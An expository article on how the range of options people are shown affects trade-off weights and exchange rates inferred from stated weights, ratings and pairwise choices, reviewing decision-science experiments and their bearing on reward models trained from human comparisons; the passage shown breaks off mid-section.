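# How the range of options people are shown affects trade-off weights learned from comparisons

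## What is a trade-off weight, and why does the range of options matter?

A trade-off weight is a number that expresses how much one good counts against another for a person who cannot have more of both. For example, someone may have to choose between a job that pays more and one that gives longer vacations. From enough such choices, or from ratings of enough such jobs, an analyst can work out how much salary that person would give up for one more day of vacation. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) gives the example of a health-care provider that knows how much its customers think a year of life is worth, and can then pay for every life-saving treatment that costs no more than that per year of life saved.

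What people would give up ought to depend on what they care about, but experiments since the 1970s have shown that it can also depend on how widely the listed options vary. For example, people may put a different dollar value on a vacation day when the jobs differ by twenty days of vacation than when they differ by ten.

This matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many systems with a reward model, a program that scores behaviour, and they fit that model to people's choices between pairs of responses, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, the source of those responses determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

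### Attributes, ranges and value functions

An attribute is a way in which options differ, such as price, delay or accuracy. Its range is the difference between its highest and lowest levels among the options. If the jobs on a list pay between $25,000 and $35,000, the range of salary is $10,000.

A value function converts the level of an attribute into a score for how desirable that level is. By convention, the worst level scores 0 and the best scores 100 (or 1, or 10). The function may curve. In an example from the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), raising a crisis-response centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The simplest value function is a straight line, on which every extra unit adds the same amount. The calculations below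 assume a straight line unless noted otherwise.

To score a whole option, analysts usually add up its scores on the separate attributes after multiplying each by a weight. This is the additive value model:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the option's score on the first attribute, w₁ is the weight on that attribute, and the weights sum to 1. The model is valid only if the trade-off between any two attributes stays the same whatever the level of a third. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for the words "it depends". If a person cannot say what a vacation day is worth without knowing whether the job allows work from home, a weighted sum is the wrong model of that person's preferences. Dependence on the range is a separate problem, in which the trade-off changes because the other jobs on the list have changed, even though the two jobs being compared have not.

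A normalised weight in this model is the value of moving from the worst level to the best on one attribute, as a share of the total for all attributes. Every attribute is scored from 0 to 100, whether the real difference between its worst and best levels is large or trivial, so the weight has to reflect how much that difference matters.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) uses the example of three televisions priced at $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. On a local scale, the analyst takes the ends from the list itself, so the cheapest television scores 10 points, the most expensive scores 0, and a $150 difference fills the whole scale. On a global scale, the analyst sets the ends beforehand at the best and worst prices the buyer has in mind. If those are $4,000 and $6,000, the same $150 difference is only 0.75 points. Both scales are legitimate, but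 for the two analyses to describe the same buyer, the weight on price, relative to the other weights, has to be about thirteen times smaller on the local scale.

When people call an attribute important, they usually aren't considering how much the options differ on it. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, gives the example of buying a family car. Buyers rightly call safety very important, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, going from the worst to the best gains almost nothing, so safety should get a low weight. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, argue that a weight for importance alone has no mathematical definition. They instead ask how much a swing from worst to best on one attribute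 matters compared with a swing from worst to best on another, a method called swing weighting. When they taught it to engineering students at West Point, they found that students would say they understood it and then go back to weighting by importance.

### Per-unit weights and exchange rates

A normalised weight is of little use outside the decision at hand, because it refers to one particular list of options. A per-unit weight carries over to other lists, because it is the value of one natural unit of an attribute, such as one day, one dollar or one minute. The ratio of two per-unit weights is an exchange rate, such as the dollars of salary that make up for losing one vacation day. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another.

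A short derivation connects the two kinds of weight. Let R be the range of an attribute, and let its score run in a straight line from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. One extra unit then raises the score by 1/R. Multiply by the normalised weight w, and one unit adds w/R to the total value of the option. That is the per-unit weight, b = w/R. Turned round, the normalised weight is proportional to the per-unit weight times the range:

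wᵢ = bᵢRᵢ / (b₁R₁ + b₂R₂ + … + bₙRₙ)

The division only makes the weights sum to 1, and it cancels out of any exchange rate. So the exchange rate between attributes i and j is (wᵢ/Rᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ/Rⱼ). If tastes stay fixed and one range doubles, the ratio of that attribute's normalised weight to any other attribute's also doubles.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, illustrate the point with apartments. Suppose a tenant values a cut in rent from $300 to $280 as much as a cut in the distance to work from 15 miles to 5, an exchange rate of $2 a mile. Suppose also that the $20 is worth 10 points on a 100-point rent scale and the ten miles are worth 50 points on a 100-point distance scale. For the two changes to count equally, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If 15 and 5 miles are instead the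 worst and best distances on the list, the ten miles are worth all 100 points and rent needs ten times the weight of distance, even though the tenant's exchange rate is still $2 a mile.

### A worked example: the price of a vacation day

Baron describes an experiment by the psychologist Gregory Fischer that used jobs differing in salary and vacation. Starting salaries ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and vacations ranged either from 5 to 25 days or from 10 to 20. Suppose a person values a vacation day at $250 of salary, a figure chosen here only for the arithmetic.

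If vacations range from 5 to 25 days, the swing from worst to best is 20 days, worth $5,000. The swing in salary is worth $10,000, so the normalised weights are 1/3 for vacation and 2/3 for salary. If vacations range from 10 to 20 days instead, their swing is worth only $2,500, and with the salary swing unchanged the weights should become 0.2 and 0.8. The ratio between the weights halves, from 1:2 to 1:4, but the weight on vacation falls by less than half because the two weights must still sum to 1. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt give the general rule that if the value of the swing on one attribute changes by a factor T, a normalised weight of w should become Tw / (Tw + 1 − w). Here w is 1/3 and T is 1/2, which gives 0.2.

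Suppose the person sees the shorter range and still gives the weights as 1/3 and 2/3. Ten days are now worth $5,000 (half of $10,000), so one day is worth $500. The price of a vacation day has doubled, although the person has learned nothing about vacations or money. The table gives the price that other answers would imply.

| Weight on vacation, 10-day range | Implied value of ten days | Implied value of one day |
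|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (too much adjustment) | $1,765 | $176 |
| 0.20 (full adjustment) | $2,500 | $250 |
| 0.25 (partial adjustment) | $3,333 | $333 |
| 0.33 (no adjustment) | $5,000 | $500 |

A range effect is a change in a person's exchange rate that comes only from a change in the range. The table also shows that two seemingly opposite complaints in the research can describe the same behaviour. Decision analysts, who ask people to state normalised weights, complain that the weights change too little when the range changes. Researchers who infer exchange rates from ratings or choices complain that the rates change when they should stay constant. The person who keeps 1/3 and 2/3 fits both complaints, because the unchanged weight and the doubled exchange rate are the same answer in different units. Baron makes this connection in describing Fischer's experiment, where people who left their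 weights alone showed inconsistent rates of substitution between salary and vacation.

"Range sensitivity" is therefore desirable in one literature and undesirable in the other. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, treats it as a requirement that, other things equal, an attribute's normalised weight should be greater when its range is wider. A finding that "range had no effect" is therefore undesirable for normalised weights but desirable for exchange rates. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found that people adjusted their weights too little. Their range sensitivity index is 0 for someone who keeps the old weights and 1 for someone who adjusts fully.

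This kind of error can change which option ranks first. Monat imagines a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on the list cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is the best on everything except price, and the cheapest is no better than the other two on anything else. With local scales and unchanged weights, the cheapest car wins easily, because all the advantages of the most expensive car are together worth only about $86, less than the extra $200 it costs. Fully adjusting the weights for the narrow range of prices lowers the weight on price to about 0.18. The same advantages are then worth about $920, and the most expensive car wins. Monat designed the example to show the error at its worst, with a heavy weight on an attribute that hardly varies. If the options differ substantially on every attribute,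 the same mistake may not change the ranking.

If a value function is curved, a person with stable preferences could show different average exchange rates over different ranges. In the crisis-response centre, an extra call an hour is worth more at the bottom of the scale than at the top, so its average value over a short range may differ from its average over a long one. That difference would come from the levels each range covers, not from its width as such. Fischer's experiment partly avoids this problem because its vacation ranges, 10 to 20 days and 5 to 25 days, both have their midpoint at 15. If the value of an extra day changes at a constant rate, a day is worth the same on average over both ranges. This would not hold for ranges of 5 to 15 and 5 to 25 days, because with diminishing returns the shorter range leaves out the least valuable days.

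### When the range may rightly matter

The case for a constant exchange rate rests on Baron's view that the utility of an outcome is the extent to which it achieves a person's goals. That depends on the outcome itself, not on the other options shown. If going from 50 to 100 minutes is worth as much to somebody as going from $20 to $40, that should remain true whether the dollar amounts shown range from $20 to $40 or from $2 to $400. Baron allows two exceptions, both of which follow from the same view.

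The range of options can affect a trade-off weight by telling people what a number means. If a teacher grades on a curve, scoring 40 points on an exam instead of 30 helps a student more when the class scored between 20 and 50 than when it scored between 0 and 60. The student values a better grade equally in both cases, but the spread of scores changes how much ten points improves the grade. Something similar happens with technical quantities that people cannot judge on their own. Baron gives the example of total harmonic distortion, a figure shown on audio equipment labels. Few shoppers know whether a given difference is audible, so the spread among the models in the shop may be their only clue.

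Respondents can reasonably use the spread of options as a clue to which differences are large, but the resulting weight is only as reliable as that clue. The spread is some evidence if the models in the shop are typical of what manufacturers sell, but not if an experimenter picked the levels to suit a study design. Even when respondents reason correctly, the exchange rate an analyst infers from their answers may be wrong for any other set of options.

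The range can also matter because people may be disappointed about what they did not get. Winning $80 may be more pleasant when $80 is the first prize than when the first prize is $160, because the winner of $80 has then missed the top prize. That disappointment is part of what happens to the person, so it belongs in the value of the outcome. But someone who receives $80 and never hears of a larger prize would not feel this disappointment, so a weight that includes it would misstate what the money is worth to them.

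Neither exception does much to justify a person's price for a vacation day doubling when the jobs on the list become more alike. People know what a day off is before they see any list. Disappointment might play some part if a 20-day vacation feels better when it is the longest on offer than when another job offers 25 days, but it would have to be strong to account for $250 a day.

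## Do people adjust the weights they state when the range changes?

Analysts sometimes need to apply people's weights to a different set of options from the one those people had in mind. In 1977, Otway and Edwards compared sites for nuclear waste disposal using weights from experts, who had often assumed much wider ranges than those of the actual sites. Otway and Edwards recalculated the weights with a formula instead of asking the experts again. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt designed their 1978 experiments to test whether asking people again would give the same result.

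### The 1978 experiments

The first experiment involved 24 psychology students at the University of Southern California, and the results cover the 20 who could follow the instructions. Each student evaluated five apartments and five sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, with six attributes in each problem. They used SMART, giving the least important attribute a weight of 10 and the others multiples of that. The instructions explicitly required them to take ranges into account. In the practice problem about cars, a weight of 50 on trunk size and 10 on interior noise meant that losing a tenth of the value available on trunk size was five times as bad as losing a tenth on noise.

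The students then did both problems again with a new range for one attribute in each. Break-ins near the apartments ran from 0 to 20 a year in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. Environmental damage from the plant ran from 0 to $16 million or from 0 to $12 million. Half the students saw the ranges widen and half saw them narrow. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found each student's correct new weight by comparing the scores the student gave the same levels before and after the change.

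Only one of the 40 new weights was correct. Of the 40, 19 moved in the right direction, though usually not far enough, 16 moved in the wrong direction, and five stayed the same.

Some of this could be ordinary inconsistency. The students restated all six weights from scratch, and the correct change was typically only about 0.05. No group restated its weights with the range unchanged, which would have shown how much people's answers vary anyway. But random errors should roughly cancel out in an average, and the averages hardly moved. Where the range widened, the mean weight should have risen from 0.212 to 0.285, but it rose only to 0.216. Where the range narrowed, it should have fallen from 0.275 to 0.233, but it ended at 0.276. The effect on decisions was small, though, since the best option under a student's new weights differed from the best option under the correct weights in only 3 of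 the 40 cases.

In the second experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt gave 69 students a much simpler problem with a larger change in range. Three cars differed only in gas mileage (10, 20 or 30 miles per gallon) and heaviness. The students read that the experimenter gave mileage a weight of 2/3 and heaviness a weight of 1/3, so they did not need preferences of their own. They also read that someone had then found a way to double every car's mileage, to 20, 40 and 60. Since the mileage range had doubled, the ratio of the weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1, or 0.8 for mileage and 0.2 for heaviness.

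Of the 34 students who had to say whether the weights should change at all, 24 said no and five gave exactly the right answer. The other 35 read that the weights ought to change and had to say in which direction. Thirteen of them gave weights that did not sum to 1. Among the rest, 14 moved the weight on mileage the wrong way and 7 moved it the right way, only one of them by the right amount. (The published counts for this group add up to 36, one too many.)

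Some of the 14 may have had a good reason. Over 600 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 40 gallons of fuel, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 20. For a driver who cares about fuel bills, doubling every car's mileage halves the value of the swing, so mileage should get less weight. This reasoning didn't fit the experimenter's stated values, which rose in a straight line with miles per gallon, but a student could easily have missed that. It also doesn't justify the answer of the 24 students who wanted no change, because the weight should change whether value depends on fuel saved or on miles per gallon.

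### Why a stated weight might not move

People can usually rank attributes by importance before they have seen any options. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore suggested that people already have a plausible set of options and ranges in mind, and would change their weights only if something radically changed that set, not if they saw a slightly different list of five apartments.

If that is right, the weights may be sensible for the range people have in mind rather than the range they are shown. Suppose someone thinks of vacations as running from 5 to 25 days and gives vacation a weight of 1/3. That weight is correct for that range, but an analyst would be wrong to apply it to a list on which vacations run only from 10 to 20 days.

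There is some evidence that people do bring their own ranges. When Monat asked 42 people to rate the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88% said they had compared the two with other restaurants they knew. But they were scoring restaurants, not weighting attributes, so the result supports only part of the suggestion.

Another possibility is that people tend to give similar answers whatever the quantities involved. Baron cites a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips (1995) in which people were willing to pay only about 20% more for car safety devices that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for devices that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. An imagined range cannot easily explain this, because the question stated the size of the reduction. Baron treats undersensitive weights as part of the same general problem, but leaves open whether all forms of the problem have the same cause.

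Moral conviction may make people less responsive still. Poliquin (2010), in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, asked people how much of one good would justify a loss of another, such as how many jobs it would be worth losing to save species from extinction. The quantities varied by either 25% or 75% around the same midpoint, and the amounts people named should have varied more when the quantities did. They did among people who thought the action could sometimes be acceptable, but not among those who had first said they could imagine no case in which it would be. The comparison uses 126 answers from 62 people and excludes everyone who refused to name an amount.

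### The range sensitivity index

The range sensitivity index (RSI) of von Nitzsch and Weber uses the ratio of an attribute's weight to the combined weight of all the others. If w is the normalised weight, that ratio is r = w/(1 − w), and

RSI = (r_stated − r_old) / (r_correct − r_old)

Here r_old comes from the weight the person gave for the first range, r_stated from the weight they give for the new range, and r_correct from the weight that would keep the exchange rate the same.

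In the vacation example, the old weight is 1/3, so r_old is 0.5. When the range shrinks to ten days, the correct weight is 0.2, so r_correct is 0.25. Suppose the person states a weight of 0.25, which makes r_stated 0.333. The RSI is then (0.333 − 0.5) / (0.25 − 0.5), or 0.67, so the person has made two-thirds of the required adjustment. Someone who goes too far and states 0.15 has an RSI of about 1.3, and someone who moves the weight in the wrong direction has a negative RSI.

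The index measures only whether a person's two answers agree. It uses the first weight as the benchmark, so someone who starts with a badly mistaken exchange rate and applies the same rate to the new range still has an RSI of 1.

Von Nitzsch and Weber compared two methods. In the direct ratio method, people state how many times as important one attribute is as another. In a regression procedure, people evaluate whole options, and the analyst works out which weights fit the evaluations best. People adjusted too little with both methods, but the regression procedure came closer to the correct weights. According to Monat, the RSI values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Monat also cites a later study by Gedenk and Sattler (2005), where the values ran from 0.07 to 0.73, also with a mean of 0.34.

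For the person in the vacation example, whose true price is $250 a day, an RSI of 0.34 would mean a price of $415 over the shorter range. The lowest and highest RSI values, 0.17 and 0.75, would give prices of about $458 and $313.

Von Nitzsch and Weber also tried weights based on an "intuitive range", and these were no better than the weights people gave for other ranges. That counts against the idea that people have a definite range in mind and that analysts only need to use it. Monat objects that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the best and worst levels they could think of, so their intuitive ranges were still tied to the options on the list. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the idea hasn't been tested.

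### Fischer's comparison of three methods

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt wondered whether the word "importance" was part of the reason people didn't adjust their weights enough, and proposed asking instead how much people would like to move from the worst level to the best on each attribute. Gregory Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments that compared an importance question with two alternatives. The experiments used job offers with the same salary and vacation ranges as the vacation example.

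People gave direct importance weights by assigning a number to each attribute's range. For swing weights, they judged the less important swing as a fraction of the more important one, such as a fifth.

The third method was a trade-off judgment. As Baron describes it, people changed a value on the more important attribute, for instance by lowering the top salary, until the two swings mattered equally. Someone who values a vacation day at $250 would lower the top salary to $30,000 to match a swing of 20 days, and to $27,500 to match a swing of 10. The analyst then calculates the weights from that answer, using a value function for each attribute.

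The table shows the RSI values Monat reports for each method. The last column applies them to the vacation example, where the consistent price is $250.

| Method | RSI | Implied price of a vacation day |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance weights | 0.12 | $470 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | $345 |
| Trade-off judgments | 0.63 to 0.78 | $305 to $343 |

People who stated weights directly barely adjusted them when the range changed. With the other two methods, people adjusted noticeably more, but still less than they should have.

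Fischer explained the pattern with the value-comparison hypothesis. The more a method forces people to compare values, or differences in value, across attributes, the more their weights should respond to the range. Someone can call salary "very important" without thinking about vacations. But to say how high their salary would have to rise for the raise to be worth ten more days off, they have to consider both the money and the days.

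Swing and trade-off questions also make the range harder to overlook, so people may adjust their weights better simply because they notice it. The 1978 results count somewhat against this explanation, since those students were explicitly told to consider the range and still failed to adjust.

*An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) reports a later and better test. It compared direct ratio weights, swing weights and trade-off weights with the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method in which people compare attributes two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Lin used a "bottom-up" version, in which people compare the options on each attribute before they weight the attributes, so they know what the options offer. Even so, weights from the analytic hierarchy process and the direct ratio method were significantly less sensitive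 to the range than swing weights and trade-off weights.

Lin's result fits Fischer's hypothesis if the hypothesis is about comparing specific changes, such as ten vacation days with $2,500, rather than comparing attributes in general. People who use the analytic hierarchy process compare attributes with each other, and in the bottom-up version they have already looked at the options, but they do not have to compare one specific change with another.

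The evidence does not clearly favour trade-off judgments over swing weights. The lowest RSI for trade-off judgments, 0.63, is almost the same as the 0.62 for swing weights. Fischer found that trade-off judgments gave the most important attribute more weight than either of the other methods. The RSI only measures how the weights change, so it cannot show which method weighted that attribute correctly. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026) considers a related hypothesis, that using the most important attribute to build the comparisons raises that attribute's weight.

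Even an RSI of 0.62 can leave a large error. Monat applied it to the three nearly identically priced cars, where the buyer starts with a weight of 0.7 on price and the correct weight is about 0.18. With that RSI, the weight falls only to about 0.51, and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 points to 4.94. The RSI measures movement in the ratio between weights, which has gone 62% of the way to its correct value, while the price weight itself has gone only 37% of the way. In the 1978 apartment and gas-plant problems, by contrast, much worse adjustment rarely changed which option came out best.

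### What Beattie and Baron measured

Monat's review also lists a 1991 study by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron among those in which people failed to adjust their weights, reporting that weights were insensitive to the range in five of six experiments. According to Monat, Weber and Borcherding (1993) interpreted the study the same way in an earlier review. Both sets of reviewers appear to have confused two kinds of weight.

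Beattie and Baron's participants rated whole options, and the weights came from how much the ratings changed when each attribute changed. Baron says the participants' rates of substitution mostly stayed the same when the range changed, as a consistent person's should. Poliquin, discussing Beattie's 1988 account of this research, also concludes that people behaved as the theory requires.

In the vacation example, ratings that imply $250 a day over both ranges would have an RSI of 1. Monat lists this kind of result alongside studies with RSI values near zero.

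Monat also reverses the result of the remaining experiment, which used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill. Monat describes it as the one that showed substantial range sensitivity, but it was the one in which the exchange rate changed with the range. Beattie and Baron thought this change was reasonable, because people could judge what a score meant only by looking at the other scores.

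Monat's entry for Levin, Kim and Corry (1976) probably needs the same correction. Their participants judged students from midterm and final exam grades, and the weights did not vary with the range of grades. If those weights came from how the judgments changed with each grade, as the task suggests, stable weights were the right result.

Monat also cites *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect* (Yeung and Soman, 2005) as evidence of poor adjustment. Its results point in the direction Monat claims, but it measured preferences between options, not stated weights. Yeung and Soman found that a given difference looks smaller when the range is wider, and that the size of this effect depends on how easy the attribute is to judge. When both ranges widened, preference shifted towards the option with more of the easily judged attribute, which would not have happened if people had kept a constant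 exchange rate between the attributes.

The next table sets out what each of these studies compared across ranges.

| Study | Quantity compared | What should happen when the range widens | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt | Normalised weight | It rises | Hardly any change on average |
| Von Nitzsch and Weber | Normalised weight | It rises | About a third of the required change |
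| Fischer | Normalised weight | It rises | From 12% to 78% of the required change, depending on the method |
| Lin | Normalised weight | It rises | More change with swing and trade-off methods |
| Beattie and Baron | Exchange rate | It stays the same | Mostly stayed the same |
| Yeung and Soman | Preference between options | It stays the same | It shifted |

Monat concludes from the literature that people "do not and cannot adequately adjust" their weights for the range. The studies of stated weights support "do not", but Beattie and Baron's result, read correctly, makes "cannot" harder to defend. Their participants' ratings were mostly consistent with full adjustment, even though nobody had asked them to adjust.

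## Do ratings and choices shift with the range shown?

Beattie and Baron's results suggest that inferring weights from people's judgments of whole options could avoid the problems with stated weights. AI developers collect feedback in much the same way, since their raters judge complete responses and never have to say how much brevity they would give up for more accuracy. But other psychologists who ran similar experiments in the 1990s found that the exchange rates inferred this way changed with the range of options people saw.

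### Experiments that disagree

According to Baron, the exceptions to Beattie and Baron's stable exchange rates mainly involved numbers with no clear connection to anything people want, such as exam scores. Lynch, Chakravarti and Mitra (1991) also found mostly stable judgments of hypothetical cars, except in one study of novice buyers. Their evidence is harder to interpret because they measured correlations. When the cars on a list vary more in price, price accounts for more of the variation in the ratings, so the correlation between price and ratings rises even if the buyer's exchange rate stays the same.

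Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke reported the opposite in *Trade-Offs Depend on Attribute Range* (1994), for attributes that students know well. Noguchi and Stewart (2018) describe one of the experiments in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*. People rated how attractive many apartments were, based on rent and commute time. Commutes ran from 10 to 26 minutes in one condition and from 1 to 50 minutes in the other. The difference in attractiveness between a 10-minute and a 26-minute commute was smaller when the range was wider.

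Suppose someone judged a commute purely by its position in the range shown. The 16 minutes between 10 and 26 would cover all of the narrow range but only a third of the wide one, so they would count for a third as much in the wide range. If the rents stayed the same, the extra rent this person would pay to avoid those minutes would also fall to a third.

A compressed rating scale would not explain the result. Someone who has seen a 50-minute commute may save the lowest ratings for it and rate everything else closer together, but this would shrink the effects of rent and commute by the same proportion, leaving the exchange rate between them unchanged.

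In *Attribute Range and Response Range*, Cooke and Mellers (1995) tested a subtler version of this idea, that an attribute has more effect when its range resembles the range of the response scale. Two groups rated students' overall performance from two exam scores and an essay grade, one group on a narrow scale and the other on a wide one. In both groups, the same exam scores affected ratings more when the range of exam scores was narrow, so the response scale doesn't explain the effect. It is less clear whether the raters were inconsistent, because people can legitimately use the spread of exam scores to judge how much ten points are worth.

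### Apartments, ratings and choices

Mellers and Cooke then compared ratings with choices in *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* (1996). People either rated the attractiveness of apartments or chose between them. The apartments differed in monthly rent and distance to campus, with either a narrow range of rents and a wide range of distances, or the reverse. Each task was used with both combinations of ranges, and 25 apartments appeared in all four conditions.

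Changing only the context or only the task reversed preferences between some pairs of apartments. The apartment closest to campus, which was also the most expensive, ranked anywhere from the 28th to the 80th percentile, or 7th to 20th place among 25.

If the two extreme conditions differed in both task and context, the range alone can't account for the whole gap of 13 places. The range should have lowered this apartment's rank most when rents varied little and distances varied a lot, because each dollar of rent then counts for more and each mile counts for less. The task has a separate effect because, according to Mellers, Weber and colleagues in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, the attribute that people judge more important has a greater effect in choices than in ratings. Choosing would therefore have pushed the expensive apartment down if rent mattered more to these people,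 and up if distance did.

Mellers and Cooke argue that the range and the task act on different parts of the judgment. The range changes the scale values, meaning how far apart two rents or two distances seem. The task changes the weights, meaning how much rent and distance matter psychologically. Suppose one mile moves the scale value of distance by s_d, and one dollar moves the scale value of rent by s_r. If the weights are w_d and w_r, then

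price of a mile = (w_d × s_d) / (w_r × s_r)

Suppose, for example, that ratings imply $10 a mile in one context and $20 in the other, so the range has doubled the ratio of s_d to s_r. If choosing instead of rating raises the relative weight on distance by 50%, choices should imply $15 and $30. The range still doubles the price of a mile, although the task has changed both prices.

On this account, replacing ratings with choices does not avoid range effects. Someone who needs only the exchange rate can also ignore the distinction between scale values and weights, because a change in either alters the price of a mile.

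### Magnitude effects

Experimenters who widen a range usually raise its highest value too. Baron calls the distance from zero to the highest value the magnitude. He notes that the wider ranges also had higher magnitudes in the work of Beattie and Baron and in that of Mellers and Cooke. People can respond to magnitude even when the range stays the same.

In a classic study by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), most people said they would drive 20 minutes to another branch of a store to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but far fewer would do so to save $5 on a $125 jacket. The $5 buys the same things either way, but it is 33% of the calculator's price and only 4% of the jacket's. In Baron's study of government medical insurance, people would pay less to cure a fixed number of patients when more patients could not be cured.

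In the commute experiment, the longest commute was 26 minutes in one condition and 50 in the other. Sixteen minutes is 62% of 26 but 32% of 50. Someone who judged each commute as a share of the longest one would therefore give the same 16 minutes about half as much weight in the wider set, even if they ignored the shortest commute. Range and magnitude both predict less weight in the wider set, so the result cannot show which one people used.

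Baron tried to separate them in an experiment with 53 people, mostly students. They rated purchases from 1 to 9, given the price, the travel time to the store and the warranty. CD players cost around $100 and television sets three times as much. In every group of eight purchases, the first two set the ranges. In one condition, prices varied by $40 and travel times by an hour. In the other, prices varied by $20 and travel times by two hours.

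The ranges had almost no effect. The ratings implied that an hour was worth $43.60 when the range of prices was small and $46.13 when it was large. If people had judged everything by its position in the range, the value of an hour would have quadrupled, because each dollar would have counted for half as much and each hour for twice as much. The manipulation was weak, though, since six of the eight purchases were the same in both conditions.

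The price level very strongly affected the value of an hour, which was $20.32 with the cheaper product and $89.33 with the more expensive one. (The published text swaps these figures, apparently by mistake, since the swapped version contradicts the chapter's conclusions.) But tripling all the prices also tripled their range, and the expensive product was always a television. If people had given the televisions the same ratings as the CD players, the value of an hour would have tripled.

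The same people also said how much they would pay for a closer store. For a CD player, they would pay $15.68 to save an hour of travel and about $10.80 to save half an hour, which works out to $21.63 an hour. Baron counts this as a range effect. It differs from the effect in the apartment studies, where the other options changed rather than the size of the improvement. It is more like the result for car safety devices, for which people paid only slightly more when the reduction in risk tripled.

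### Four options on a screen, or two

Baron's second experiment is a better test of the range because it kept the highest price and longest travel time fixed. Eighty people considered buying audio or video equipment at various prices and distances from home. Prices ran from $100 to $120 when travel times ran from 0 to 120 minutes, and from $80 to $120 when travel times ran from 60 to 120 minutes.

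Each screen had four purchases. The first two set the ranges of price and travel time, and the other two, which were the same in both conditions, tested the ranges' effect. For example, one screen began with a $100 purchase 120 minutes away and a $120 purchase with no travel. The matching screen in the other condition began with an $80 purchase 120 minutes away and a $120 purchase 60 minutes away. Both screens then offered a $120 purchase 60 minutes away and a $100 purchase 120 minutes away.

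On half the screens, people rated each of the four purchases from 1 to 9. On the other half, they compared the first purchase with the second and the third with the fourth, also on a nine-point scale. The screens appeared in random order. A programming error lost the ratings of 28 people, leaving 52.

In the ratings, the range changed which purchase people preferred. On average, they rated the cheaper test purchase 0.30 points higher when prices varied little and the quicker one 0.34 points higher when prices varied more, a statistically clear difference (t = 4.67). In the comparisons, Baron found no significant effect of the range (t = 0.94). Adding $100 to every price, which leaves the range unchanged, had no significant effect in either task.

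The results of the two experiments almost mirror each other:

| Task | Effect of range | Effect of price level |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, ratings | Almost none | Large, but the range grew too |
| Second experiment, ratings | Clear | None detected |
| Second experiment, comparisons | None detected | None detected |

Baron suggests that people judge values against zero when nothing else marks the low end, and against the range when they can see both ends. That would explain the results of the second experiment, but it doesn't fit the first well, because the instructions there told people that the first two purchases were the worst and the best.

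Baron has a simpler explanation for the difference between ratings and comparisons. People who give a very cheap purchase a high rating feel obliged to give a more expensive one a lower rating. When they compare two purchases, their other answers do not constrain them.

Judging by the list of purchases, something besides the width of the range may have contributed. In five of the seven basic sets with a narrow range of prices, one of the first two purchases was plainly better than the quicker test purchase, usually because it cost the same and took less time. In only two of the seven was one of them plainly better than the cheaper test purchase. With the wide range of prices, this was true of the quicker test purchase in two sets and the cheaper one in five. People may have rated a purchase lower because they had just seen a better version of it, rather than because a dollar or a minute mattered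 less to them.

If range effects come only from other options on the screen, methods that show two options at a time should largely avoid them. That would help AI developers, whose raters usually compare two responses. But the null result is weak evidence that these methods avoid range effects. The data could not distinguish the effect from zero (t = 0.94), and Baron did not directly test whether it was smaller in comparisons than in ratings.

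The more serious problem is that the range changed from screen to screen. Everyone saw both ranges, mixed in random order, so an effect that builds up over a session would have influenced both conditions equally and would not have shown up in the comparison. A rater who works through hundreds of pairs from the same source could develop a sense of what counts as a large difference, and this experiment could not have detected that effect. In the 1996 apartment study, the context was the whole set of apartments instead of a single screen, and preferences shifted in choices as well as ratings.

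There is also evidence that a choice between two options may depend on pairs shown earlier. Noguchi and Stewart describe a study in which people chose between two computers, one of which had more memory at $2.50 per extra kilobyte. People were less likely to choose it if an earlier pair had offered extra memory at $0.22 a kilobyte, and more likely if the earlier price was $17.50. The earlier pairs changed the price per kilobyte as well as the range, so this was not purely a range effect.

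Choices between two options are not especially resistant to context in general, either. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies of context effects, though none varied the range of options. In one, people chose between a box of two macarons and a box of three that would arrive a week later. When the smaller box was available immediately, 43% chose to wait, but when both deliveries were about a year away, 88% did. Among people who instead said what they would pay for each box, the figures were 76% and 88%.

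### Attributes that are hard to judge

Beattie and Baron found range effects mainly for numbers whose meaning was unclear. Yeung and Soman tested this by changing how easy the same attributes were to judge. They showed 120 students six handheld computers and asked which of two they preferred. These two stayed the same throughout, while the other four had either narrow or wide ranges of both price and quality. Effective prices ran from $242 to $795 in the narrow condition and from $66 to $1,058 in the wide one.

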